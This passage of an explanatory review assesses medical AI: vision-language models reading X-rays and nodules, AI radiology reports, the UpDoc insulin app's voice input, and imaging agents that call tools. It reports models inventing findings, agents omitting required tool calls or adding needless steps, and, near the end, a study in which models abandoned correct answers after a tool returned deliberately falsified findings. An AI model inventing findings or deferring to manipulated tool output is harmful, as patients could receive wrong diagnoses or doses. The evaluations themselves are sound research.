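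Several chatbots appear to have the same imbalance as BiomedCLIP at its default setting. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* covers GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 on more than 10,000 chest X-rays. All three had high specificity and low sensitivity for pneumothorax (collapsed lung), whatever its size. The researchers suggest using the models to help confirm a pneumothorax but say it is unsafe to use them to rule one out. It is hard to tell from the written answers alone whether the models missed the signs or needed too much evidence before reporting a pneumothorax. Lowering the threshold for reporting one would help only in the second case.

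### Nodules missing from written reports

A model that writes a whole report can also miss a finding by leaving it out. Mizuho Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University tested this with lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. Their results appeared in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in August 2026, and the radiology news site AuntMinnie described them in *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*. The researchers used 247 chest X-rays from a Japanese database, 154 with one nodule and 93 with none. CT scans had confirmed the nodules, which averaged 17.3 mm across.

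The team prompted five of the six VLMs for a "concise report" without mentioning nodules. The sixth, CheXpert Plus, took no text prompt. Two radiologists read the reports and decided together whether each one described a nodule.

| Model | Nodules reported, of 154 | False alarms, of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 42 (27.3%) | 27 (29.0%) |
| RadVLM | 17 (11.0%) | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 (7.8%) | 11 (11.8%) |
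| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (6.5%) | 6 (6.5%) |
| MedGemma-4b | 8 (5.2%) | 0 |
| CheXpert Plus | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (4.3%) |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported nodules slightly more often in patients who had none than in patients who had them. Flagging 29% of X-rays at random would have worked as well. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-VL and CheXpert Plus also did no better than random flagging at their own rates. Only RadVLM and MedGemma showed signs of detecting nodules. They reported very few, but every one was in a patient who had a nodule. The preprint *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs* reports that the models did best on obvious nodules and poorly on subtle ones.

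Nishio and colleagues did not test dedicated nodule-detection software or human readers on the same X-rays, so their results can't show how many more nodules a trained classifier would have found. Radiologists often miss small nodules too. However, any classifier that did better than chance on these images would have been more useful than four of the six VLMs.

The prompt probably also lowered the scores. A model may have detected a nodule but left it out of the report, and a direct question might have revealed more nodules. The team suggests testing prompts written for the task. The models were also small or old by the time of publication, with GPT-4o-mini dating from 2024. Even so, a patient who receives only the report won't learn about an omitted nodule, whatever the reason for the omission.

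### Fine-tuned models

The VLMs in these tests were not trained for the task, but VLMs that are can outperform specialist systems. *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction* (2025) describes a version of CLIP that predicts from a CT scan whether a patient will be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The researchers used Gemini to turn recorded features of each nodule, such as its margin and consistency, into sentences, then trained CLIP to match the sentences with the images. The model had an AUC of 0.901 on scans from a large US screening trial, higher than those of the leading earlier models.

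This is good evidence that language can improve a medical classifier. The sentences helped train the model and let it estimate features that a doctor could check. Its AUCs for those features were about 0.8. The final output was still a score, so a hospital could choose a threshold.

Developers who fine-tune a VLM must also decide whether to start from a general model or a medical one. *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared two general models, CLIP and BLIP2, with medical models related to CLIP. Without fine-tuning, the medical models usually did better on the kinds of image they had trained on. On slides of lymph-node tissue, for example, they had AUCs of around 75%, while the general models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

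The researchers then fine-tuned all the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives the AUC after fine-tuning, in percent.

| Images | CLIP (general) | BLIP2 (general) | BiomedCLIP (medical) | MedCLIP (radiology) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 85.7 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 90.4 |
| Eye photographs for glaucoma | 95.7 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 81.8 |
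| Skin lesions | 89.2 | 89.2 | 88.6 | 86.4 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.6 |

On chest X-rays, MedCLIP, which was trained on radiology images, had the lowest score of any model without fine-tuning (48.3%) and the highest with it. It came last of the four models in the table on the three kinds of image outside radiology, 14 points behind CLIP on eye photographs. Its radiology training therefore seems to have been a good starting point for fine-tuning on X-rays but a poor one for other images. Some of these differences may be noise. On the eye photographs, BiomedCLIP scored 78.3% without fine-tuning, 60.1% with a simpler method than LoRA and 92.9% with LoRA, and swings that large suggest the test is unstable.

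Takeda and Sakai (2026), in *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, also found no significant advantage for medical models. They trained simple classifiers on each model's image features, using eight kinds of medical image, from brain scans to skin photographs. But general models were more sensitive to text printed on the image. In a set of breast ultrasound scans, the features grouped images by the meaning of doctors' overlaid notes as well as by what the scan showed.

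Zhong et al. and Takeda and Sakai compared VLMs with one another, so their results are little evidence of whether a fine-tuned VLM beats a dedicated classifier. Like the VLMs fine-tuned on everyday photographs, a fine-tuned CLIP is in effect a new classifier anyway, and it still outputs a score.

### Written reports and comparisons with doctors

Systems that write whole reports cover far more than any one classifier, so researchers usually compare them with each other or with radiologists. In a 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, radiologists judged reports from four AI systems on 212 chest X-rays. They accepted up to 75.5% of the reports from Harrison.Rad 1, a model built for radiology, and between 16% and 57% of those from the other three. These figures come from *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* by Seah, the chief medical officer of Harrison.ai, which makes Harrison.Rad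 1.

A specialist report-writing model also did well in a *Radiology* study summarized in EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*. Readers compared its reports with those of radiologists and GPT-4 with vision, and ranked GPT-4 with vision last 73.6% of the time.

How AI reports compare with radiologists' reports depends on the standard used to judge them. In a 2025 challenge that Seah describes, 113 radiologists rated reports without knowing who wrote them. They accepted 65.4% of the reports by Harrison.Rad 1 and 79.6% of those by radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes another study, in which the gap was much smaller. Thoracic radiologists accepted 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of human ones under a standard criterion, but the AI reports did worse under a stricter one. The AI reports were more sensitive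 but less specific for abnormalities that need follow-up, according to ReachMD, a medical education site. Most of the radiologists surveyed did not think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace human ones.

A radiology report can seem plausible and still describe findings that aren't in the image. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images with known diagnoses. The most accurate, Gemini 2.0, was right 29.2% of the time. The findings it described were plausible for the diagnosis it gave in 95.6% of cases, but 51.7% of its answers invented a finding or misidentified the type of scan or part of the body. Across all seven models, 74.4% of answers contained such an error. A researcher quoted by the Radiological Society of North America in a debate estimated that 15–20% of reports from systems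 that write radiology reports contain unsupported statements, but expected the problem to be solved soon.

In the same tests, including the patient's age, sex and symptoms in the input raised the models' average accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%. This is an advantage over a classifier that takes only an image. However, the models often based their explanations on the symptoms and made little use of the image. If the symptoms suggest the wrong diagnosis, such a model may repeat the error instead of using the scan to correct it.

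*Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (Meddeb, Rangus et al., 2025) compared neuroradiologists with five VLMs on the same 100 brain and spine cases, using images that a neuroradiologist had already selected to show the problem. The specialists averaged 86.2% accuracy, and the best VLM, again Gemini 2.0, reached 35%. The researchers judged 28% of Gemini's diagnoses and 15% of the specialists' to be potentially harmful. The main risk from Gemini's was delayed treatment. The VLMs often confused left with right or placed an abnormality in the wrong lobe of the brain.

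These comparisons concern a much broader task than most classifiers perform. No single dedicated classifier could have taken the neuroradiology test, because it would need a category for every possible diagnosis. A VLM can therefore be far worse than a specialist doctor and still attempt a wider range of diagnoses than a classifier can. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* that VLMs could be more useful in clinics than older classifiers. They cite work in which non-expert doctors with generative AI read chest X-rays about as well as expert radiologists. They also warn that most such results come from small studies of past cases, and that performance may drop in prospective trials.

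Most of the general models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do much better. On a radiology board examination with many images, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0% and the average human candidate 72.9%, according to earlier work that von der Stück and colleagues cite. But Seah reports that the newer GPT-5.4 scored 44 on Harrison.ai's mock version of a UK image-interpretation test. The pass mark was 73.2, and the company's own Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 86.5. Harrison.ai wrote the mock test and has not released it, so other researchers can't yet check whether it favours the company's model.

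## An insulin dose calculator with a conversational front end

A language model can also only gather the inputs for a validated calculation and leave the calculation unchanged. UpDoc, a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes, works this way. Patients report their blood glucose by voice, chat or keypad, and the app tells them how much insulin to take under a plan their clinician set. FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281) on December 23, 2025, and the company announced the clearance in June 2026.

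UpDoc's core is a rule-based dose calculator, not a trained classifier. It follows the clinician's protocol and doesn't sort patients into categories, and FDA classes it as a drug dose calculator. UpDoc is still the clearest FDA-cleared example of an input collector, because its conversation is separate from its calculation and an older product does a very similar calculation from keypad entries. A classifier that needed a patient's age, blood pressure and symptoms would depend on the conversation for those inputs in the same way.

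### From a spoken reading to a dose

The summary FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter describes a system with three parts. Clinicians use a web portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients use the phone app. A cloud application computes each dose from the clinician's settings. It contains a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service.

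Suppose a clinician has prescribed 20 units of long-acting insulin a day, with a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL before breakfast. The clinician's rule, invented for this example, is to cut the dose by 20% if the latest reading is below 70. Otherwise, if the last three readings average more than 130, the dose goes up by 10%. One morning's check-in could then run as follows:

1. The patient says, "It was sixty-five this morning."
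2. The software turns the speech into text and extracts a value of 65, a unit of mg/dL and the label "fasting".
3. The calculator applies the clinician's rule and cuts the dose from 20 units to 16.
4. The agent tells the patient to eat something sweet and gives the new dose.

The FDA documents don't explain how the extraction works. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, pieced together a likely design from the manufacturer's patents. In that design, a language model fills named slots, such as "fasting glucose", and the software checks the values before passing them to the dosing algorithm. Innolitics cautions that the patents don't prove how the cleared product works.

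Patients also report the doses they took, their meals and their symptoms, so the software can record a number correctly but give it the wrong label. A reading of 190 after breakfast may be unremarkable, but if the software labels it "fasting", the calculator could raise the dose.

### A correct calculation from a wrong reading

Now suppose the software transcribes "was sixty-five" as "one sixty-five" and records 165. The two previous readings were 118 and 124, so the three average about 136. The calculator correctly applies the rule and raises the dose from 20 units to 22, which is more than a third larger than the correct dose of 16. The patient's blood glucose is already too low, and they should also have been advised to eat sugar.

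UpDoc's dose limit doesn't catch this mistake because it allows changes of up to 20% by default, and this change is only 10%. A check for implausible values would also miss it, because 165 is an ordinary reading for someone with diabetes.

Other safeguards could help. UpDoc allows daily decreases, so a correctly recorded low reading the next morning could bring the dose back down. According to the company's summary, UpDoc also prevents dose increases when a patient reports new symptoms. If the patient mentions feeling shaky, the app may reduce the dose, or lock and advise the patient to get medical care. But some patients have no symptoms when their glucose is low, and others may not mention them.

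If the software recorded a true 165 as 65, the patient would get too little insulin and an unnecessary snack. That would probably be less dangerous in the short term than getting extra insulin during an undetected low.

If UpDoc read the number back, the patient could correct it, but the FDA documents don't specify whether it does. Patients can avoid speech recognition by typing the reading or connecting a Bluetooth glucose meter. But they can mistype a reading, for example by entering 56 instead of 65, so a fair test would compare the dangerous mistakes that each method produces.

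### How often voice software gets a value wrong

No figure has been published for UpDoc, but tests of other voice systems suggest that the problem is common. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested agents that call a simulated customer to collect a missing name, date, phone number or other value. The customer was cooperative, spelled things accurately when asked and corrected wrong read-backs. An agent passed a task only if it stored the exact value in each of three conditions: an ordinary call, a noisy one and one with interruptions.

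A text version of the agent passed all 200 tasks. Four voice set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, passed between 14% and 41%. When instructions required the voice agents to read back or spell the value, correct it and confirm it, they passed between 37% and 54%, and each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

When the agents tried to verify a wrong value, they ended up with the right one only 24% to 37% of the time. Some repeated the error, and others replaced it with a new one. Each system was also 15 to 28 percentage points less accurate with the caller voice it handled worst than with the one it handled best, yet no system did more checking for the worst one.

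These figures probably overstate the risk for glucose. The agents did best on dates (60% in all three conditions), phone numbers (47%) and times (43%), and worst on medication names (2%). A two- or three-digit glucose reading is shorter than a phone number. UpDoc also avoids the hardest category, because the clinician chooses the insulin in the portal. However, a check-in collects several values, and each one adds another chance of error. In Ray and Barres's tests with three values per call, each value was right about 75% of the time, but all three were right in only 53% of calls.

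Typed chat seems much safer than speech. *SpeechGym* (2026) reports misheard values in 32% of spoken test runs, compared with 2% in text. The agent typically chose the right action and field but filled in the wrong value. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), audio input often changed whether a model used a tool at all. In a diabetes app, such an error could keep a reading from reaching the calculator.

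The useful figure for UpDoc would be how often it stores the wrong glucose value, especially how often it records a dangerously low reading as normal or high. A general accuracy figure for speech recognition wouldn't be enough. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) points out that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another.

The spoken instruction can also contain errors. *EVA-Bench* (2026) documents voice systems that dropped or changed characters when reading out codes and other exact values. Ray and Barres found clear speech defects in 2.1% to 4.1% of their agents' utterances. UpDoc's app also shows patients their current insulin instructions and past readings, so a patient who checks it can catch a misspoken dose or a misheard reading.

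### The keypad product used for comparison

UpDoc reached the market through a comparison with a predicate device, a similar product already on sale in the US. The predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which FDA cleared in February 2019. Both products calculate a patient's next insulin dose under a clinician's prescription. The table draws on UpDoc's summary and the copy of d-Nav's summary in Innolitics' *d-Nav System*.

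| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data | Keypad or connected meter | Keypad, connected meter, chat or voice |
| Symptoms | Not an input | Can change the dose or lock the app |
| Limit on each dose change | 20%, or 30% for increases in some plans | 20% unless the clinician changes it |
| Dose increases | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin |
| Dose decreases | Daily | Daily, with clinician review if they repeat |
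| Insulins supported | 11 | 14 |

UpDoc therefore has some protections that d-Nav lacks, but it can raise some doses more often, which gives a wrong reading more chances to affect the dose. UpDoc's summary lists voice and chat as a key difference from d-Nav but concludes that the device raises no new issues of safety or effectiveness. FDA accepted the comparison, although it had cautioned in 2024 that generative AI could raise safety questions that an older device doesn't.

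The d-Nav System had a predicate too, a calculator called My Insulin Doser that patients used on a website, a PC or a Palm Pilot. Over two clearances, data entry moved from a keyboard to a phone keypad and then to conversation. The last step is different in kind because conversational software has to work out what the patient meant, whereas a keypad only stores the digits the patient presses.

### The public evidence

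UpDoc's summary lists software testing, cybersecurity testing and human factors testing, which checks whether people can use a product without making dangerous mistakes. According to the summary, "no clinical testing was performed." The d-Nav summary lists the same three kinds of test, so the public record contains no new kind of evidence for the change from keypad to conversation.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc's human factors studies, whose participants included clinicians and adults with type 2 diabetes who had varying experience with technology. FDA concluded that they could operate the product without errors that would compromise safety. It also found the software documentation acceptable, including tests "across anticipated use scenarios", which may well have included misheard readings. However, FDA did not publish the number of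 participants, the number of spoken readings or an extraction error rate. By contrast, the number of collapsed lungs that VUNO's chest X-ray tool missed in its test is public.

Neither FDA document names a language model. They refer to voice and chat interfaces and to the UpDoc Agent. The information about language models comes from the company. In its June 2026 press release, UpDoc (2026) announced clearance for the first medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models". Two years earlier, Fox reported in *UpDoc to develop conversational, assistant-directed AI providers* that the company's technology used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. It isn't public whether the cleared version uses any of these. Innolitics also found no model version, prompt or settings in the FDA record.

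The press release describes a broader product than the FDA documents do. It mentions arranging lab tests and coordinating with care teams, while the clearance covers insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics wasn't sure whether the company meant the December clearance or a newer one. The law firm Steptoe later wrote in *The Weekly Inference* that it was the December clearance.

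### Changes that FDA approved in advance

FDA also authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that UpDoc can make without a new submission if they pass agreed tests. FDA's decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's summary also gives five:

- **Default settings and definitions:** the usual glucose target, the number of readings in an average, the maximum dose that clinicians can set and the definitions of symptoms.
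- **Insulin products:** newly approved insulins and updated dose ranges.
- **Dosing features:** carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals and sliding scales.
- **User interface:** new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, and changes to layout or appearance.
- **Data input:** new sources, such as Apple HealthKit or another glucose monitor, and new input modes, such as voice commands.

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. All automated tests must pass. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, and the software must make no unit conversion errors.

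An exact match is a sensible requirement for a glucose meter. If the meter sends 165, the app should store 165, and an automated test can check this. Speech is harder to test because the software could transcribe every recording in a test set correctly and still mishear a patient with a different accent or a noisy kitchen. The decision summary doesn't specify how the exact-match rule would apply to new voice commands, or how many speakers the company would have to test.

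A change to the calculator's settings can also make extraction errors more harmful. Recording 65 as 165 raises a three-reading average by about 33 points. If UpDoc used only one reading, the same mistake would raise the result by 100 points. Similarly, adding Mandarin text to the screen is a modest change, but letting patients report readings aloud in Mandarin would require new tests of how accurately the software transcribes them.

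The list doesn't include replacing the language model or rewriting its prompts. UpDoc has to assess whether any change outside the plan needs a new submission. A new model could make different mistakes when it extracts readings, even if every dosing rule stayed the same.

### The Stanford trial

The strongest evidence for adjusting insulin by voice comes from a randomized trial at four Stanford primary care clinics. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili et al., 2023) followed 32 adults with type 2 diabetes for eight weeks. Half checked in daily with an Amazon smart speaker, which asked about their glucose and insulin and then gave a dose under a protocol their clinician had chosen. The other half received usual care, in which clinicians adjusted the dose, and had a smart speaker that only reminded them to fill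 in an online log.

| Outcome | Voice software (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to reach the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| People who reached their glucose goal | 13 | 4 |
| Average share of insulin doses taken | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | Down 45.9 mg/dL | Up 23.0 mg/dL |
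| Episodes of mild low blood glucose | 11 | 10 |

These are large benefits for a small trial, and neither group had a severe episode of low blood glucose. The people using the voice software received more than four times as many dose adjustments, which probably explains most of the improvement. They logged data on an average of 50 of the 56 days. Some of the gap between the groups may come from poor records, because the researchers couldn't tell whether people in the usual-care group had skipped their insulin or just hadn't logged it.

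The trial doesn't show that voice is as accurate as a keypad. Nayak and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't compare their software with another app that used similar dosing rules. Participants reported their own readings, and the published results don't count misheard values. The voice group logged data on roughly 800 days. At one reading a day, a smart speaker that misheard 1% of readings would have made about eight errors, which could easily have gone unnoticed.

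The trial also does not validate the cleared product. The researchers built their software on Amazon's Alexa and finished it in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. They describe it as "rules based and deterministic". It handled only once-daily insulin, while UpDoc also supports mixed and mealtime insulins.

In 2024 UpDoc presented the results as a trial of its own platform, according to Fox. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive and one of the trial's researchers, called the software a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time" in a 2026 Healthcare Innovation interview, *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* The trial supports frequent, rule-based dose adjustment at home, but it provides no evidence about how accurately a language model extracts readings.

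### A sound design with an unpublished error rate

Steptoe thinks the design keeps the AI "on a short leash", since a fixed algorithm controls the dosing and the language model only handles the conversation. This is an advantage over a chatbot that calculates doses itself. If the separation works as described, the language model can't invent a dosing rule or make the calculator exceed the clinician's maximum dose. Vakili also said in the interview that physicians still double-check the system. For patients who would otherwise wait months between dose adjustments, even an imperfect voice app could be much safer than usual care.

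But the separation leaves one main risk, which is that the model may fail to extract and pass on the right facts. Innolitics, which is broadly positive about the design, argues that this is the most dangerous point. For a patient who reports one reading a day, an error rate of 1% would mean three or four wrong readings a year, while a rate of 0.01% would mean one every 27 years or so. These rates would call for very different precautions, but the public record contains no measurement of the actual rate.

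FDA may have seen figures that it didn't publish, so the missing data don't show that UpDoc is unsafe. But a hospital can't judge the conversational part from public documents and would have to ask the company for its test results. In the meantime, the hospital could have patients send glucose readings from a connected meter and use the conversation for meals, symptoms and questions. That would keep much of the convenience, and the glucose reading, the most safety-critical number, would no longer depend on speech recognition.

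The case for UpDoc's design may not apply to the company's next product. In September 2026, UpDoc announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. If a language model chooses treatments in that system, a fixed dosing rule will no longer limit the harm the model can do.

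## Agents that call medical imaging models as tools

UpDoc's language model only has to supply the inputs for one fixed calculation. A tool-calling agent also chooses the models, passes results between them and writes the answer. It can make a mistake at any of these steps, even if every imaging model performs as well as it did in validation.

### A brain MRI agent with 24 tools

In *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*, Erdur, Scholz and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose language models 24 existing tools for analysing brain scans, without training the models for the job. General-purpose language models can't yet reliably analyse three-dimensional images such as MRI scans by themselves.

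Suppose a doctor asks how much a patient's tumour has grown since the last scan. The agent has to check whether both scans line up with a standard brain atlas and whether someone has already removed the skull from the images. It then chooses a segmentation model to outline the tumour, from separate models for gliomas, meningiomas, metastases and children's tumours. Other tools match each tumour across the two scans and compute its volume, and the agent reports the change. All the tools run on local computers, so the language model receives file references and text but never the images.

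The team compared three designs. In one, a single agent had all 24 tools. The other two divided the work among specialist agents that prepared scans, outlined tumours and measured them. In the "handoffs" design, the specialists passed the whole conversation to one another, while in the "agents as tools" design they sent each other structured requests.

The tests had 150 cases about a single scan and 75 that compared scans over time. One question could ask for up to 40 values. A separate language model extracted the values from each answer, and a script compared them with the expected ones. The table shows the percentage of correct values, for single scans and then for comparisons over time.

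| Language model | Single agent | Handoffs | Agents as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 / 90.9 | 95.6 / 92.5 | 92.2 / 88.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.7 / 88.6 | 98.4 / 90.7 | 93.2 / 85.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6 / 92.4 | 96.5 / 91.4 | 85.8 / 81.2 |

A person who reviewed 30% of the cases usually gave somewhat lower scores. For GPT-5.4 with handoffs, the human figures were 95.8% and 91.3%.

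The agents chose their tools well in the two better designs. With handoffs, GPT-5.4 made 99.3% of the tool calls it should have made on single scans, and 99.3% of the calls it made belonged in the workflow. The agents-as-tools design did worse because its agents often added unnecessary steps. Some ran skull removal on scans where the skull had already been removed, which altered the images and made the tumour outlines less accurate.

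With the same tools, Gemini's accuracy on single scans varied by almost 11 points depending on the agent's design. Switching language models within the handoffs design changed accuracy by less than 3 points. A developer who reorganizes an agent therefore needs to test it again, even if every model inside it stays the same.

The team also asked the agents to apply RANO, a set of criteria for judging whether a brain tumour is responding to treatment. The best set-ups agreed with the expert rating in 26 of 30 cases and missed 2 of the 18 patients whose disease was getting worse.

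### How far the tools limit the answer

Erdur and colleagues conclude that an agent's answers can only be as correct as the output of its tools. GPT-5.4 with handoffs made exactly the expected tool calls in 64 workflows, but 17 of the resulting answers were not fully correct. If a segmentation model draws an outline too wide, the volume calculated from it will be wrong, and a language model that can't process the scan itself is unlikely to detect the error.

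Some of the 17 errors may still have come from the agent, because a perfect tool-call score means only that the right tools ran, not that the agent interpreted their results correctly. In the RANO test, one patient had a tumour volume of zero on two successive scans. The agents called this a complete response to treatment, while the expert rating was stable disease, presumably because nothing had changed between the scans. The team had written out the correct tool sequence for every case. Running those sequences with an ordinary script would have shown how many errors came from the tools alone, but the published results don't include that comparison.

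*A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification* (Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2026) did trace each error to its source, but on a much simpler task. The agent answers questions about CT slices such as "Is the liver left of the spleen?" It extracts the two organs and the relation from the question, a trained detector finds the organs, and a fixed rule compares their positions. The language model Qwen2-VL was right 51.6% of the time by itself, which is close to chance, and 94.1% of the time as part of the agent.

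The agent made 55 errors on 938 questions. The detector caused 40 of them by missing an organ or placing it inaccurately. The language model, Qwen2-VL, caused the other 15 by misreading the question, an error rate of 1.6%. When the team replaced Qwen2-VL with MedGemma and kept the same detector and rule, the agent made about 24 more errors and its accuracy fell to 91.6%.

The agent can also be less reliable than the tools it calls. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?*, built a test with simulated tools that never make mistakes, so every failure was the agent's. In the current version of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.1% of regular tasks and 32.7% of the hardest. Its plans stayed close to the correct sequence, but it increasingly passed the wrong intermediate result to the next tool. On 165 real cases with working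 tools, the maximum score implied by the tools' published accuracy was about 15% above the agents' best scores.

*NeuroAgent* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between understanding a request and carrying it out. The better language models worked out what the user wanted up to 100% of the time, but the best one correctly completed only 84.8% of the steps for preparing brain scans.

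These results are compatible. Erdur and colleagues used newer language models and 24 tools, and their workflows averaged between 5 and 13 actions. Some of the tests by Zheng and colleagues offered 169 tools, many of them irrelevant. The tools probably limit performance when a workflow is short and the choices are clear. In longer workflows, the agent's mistakes can matter more.

### Agents with and without access to the image

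In the chest X-ray agent MedRAX (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the language model receives the image as well as the tool results. The agent connects GPT-4o to a classifier for 18 conditions, models that outline organs, a report generator and two VLMs that answer questions about X-rays. In the paper's example, the classifier gives a 95% score for fluid around the lung, and the agent calls another tool to mark where the fluid is.

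Access to the image can help the agent catch a tool's mistake. In one test case, a vision-language model misidentified a chest tube, but the agent still gave the right answer after consulting other tools. Access to the image can also lead the agent to reject a correct result. Fallahpour and colleagues report that MedRAX sometimes struggled when its tools contradicted each other.

On 2,500 multiple-choice questions, MedRAX was right 63.1% of the time and GPT-4o alone 56.4%. The team didn't test the classifier alone, but they did test CheXagent, one of the two vision-language models that MedRAX can call. On a set of 380 two-choice questions, CheXagent alone scored 59.0% and MedRAX scored 52.6%, so at least on this test, users would have done better to ask CheXagent directly.

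TissueLab, an agent for medical images that includes tools for microscope slides, gives the language model a narrower role (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis*). The language model plans the workflow and writes code, while specialist models process the slide and save their results for the code to analyse. The language model doesn't have to interpret the image itself.

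One test of TissueLab was to measure how deep a bowel tumour had grown. Its tools outlined the tumour and the surface of the bowel lining. Its code found the distance from each point on the tumour's edge to the nearest point on the surface and reported the largest distance. On 105 tumour samples, these depths had a correlation of 0.84 with pathologists' measurements and an average error of 2.0 mm. Depths from an agent based on GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.38. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because models that couldn't process a full slide received a reduced image.

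A pathologist can inspect TissueLab's outlines and check the calculation, which isn't possible with a number that a VLM states. The generated procedure is also short enough to keep, so a hospital could have the agent write it once, freeze the code and validate it like any other software. Later measurements would then involve no language model.

*CXReasonAgent* (2026) describes an even more restricted system for chest X-rays. The language model chooses among tools for 12 defined tasks, and the chosen tool measures the image, applies a clinical criterion and returns the evidence and conclusion. The language model never accesses the image, so it can't produce a competing interpretation, but it could still describe the tool's result incorrectly.

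### Wrong tools and bad parameters

An agent can fail at the start by choosing the wrong tool. In the comparisons over time, Gemini's agents-as-tools set-up made 21 segmentation errors, often by choosing the wrong model for patients who had already had glioma surgery. A model designed for untreated tumours usually still returns an outline for these patients, so the user may get no warning.

Agents also skip tools they need. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) tested a cancer-care agent based on GPT-4 on cases that required 64 tool calls. The agent made 56 successfully and omitted the other 8. An omitted call is hard for a user to spot because the answer can read well without the missing result.

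After choosing a tool, an agent has to supply the right parameters, such as which image to analyse. When Ferber and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with two open models, 42% of the required calls failed with Llama 3 and 50% with Mixtral, mostly because of missing or incorrect parameters, whereas GPT-4 had no such failures.

The largest count of parameter errors comes from drug treatment rather than imaging. In *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited the logs of their own agent on 2,079 competition test questions. The agent, which could look up sources such as drug labels, made 342,515 calls that failed because a required parameter was missing. These made up more than 99% of all failures and averaged about 165 per question. This rate suggests that the agent kept repeating the same kind of faulty call,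 which a basic interface check could have caught. The agent still scored 69.6% on the competition's hidden test, so its accuracy did little to reveal the problem.

The audit also found that when a question appeared more than once, the agent chose a different letter in 154 of 155 repeats. This probably overstates how unstable the agent was, because some copies may have listed the options differently. If both copies had listed the same options in the same order, at most one of the two letters could have been right, so accuracy on those questions could hardly have exceeded 50%.

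Unlike a missing parameter, a wrong one may not produce an error message. If an agent sends last year's scan instead of this year's, the answer will be wrong even if the tool measures the tumour accurately. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026) reports that models often choose unsuitable parameters or misinterpret the output even when the call is valid.

### Ignored and overruled results

An agent can accept or reject a tool's result. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) measured how often an agent's final answer matches the tool's, using a classifier that sorts scientific papers into 40 subjects. With the largest language model they tried, which is small by current standards, the agent matched the classifier 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, and its accuracy was within about a percentage point of the classifier's. An agent with a weaker language model matched the classifier only about 60% of the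 time and was 12 to 28 percentage points less accurate than the classifier.

The better agent added almost no errors, but also no judgement of its own. The classifier came with a separate signal meant to show when its answer might be wrong. In 83% of cases, the agent made a single call, read the label and never checked that signal.

Medical agents vary much more in how often they abandon correct answers after a tool returns a false finding. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. After answering, each model could call an image-analysis tool that the researchers had set to return a false finding. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 15 of its 18 correct answers, while Claude Opus 5 abandoned 1 of its 13.

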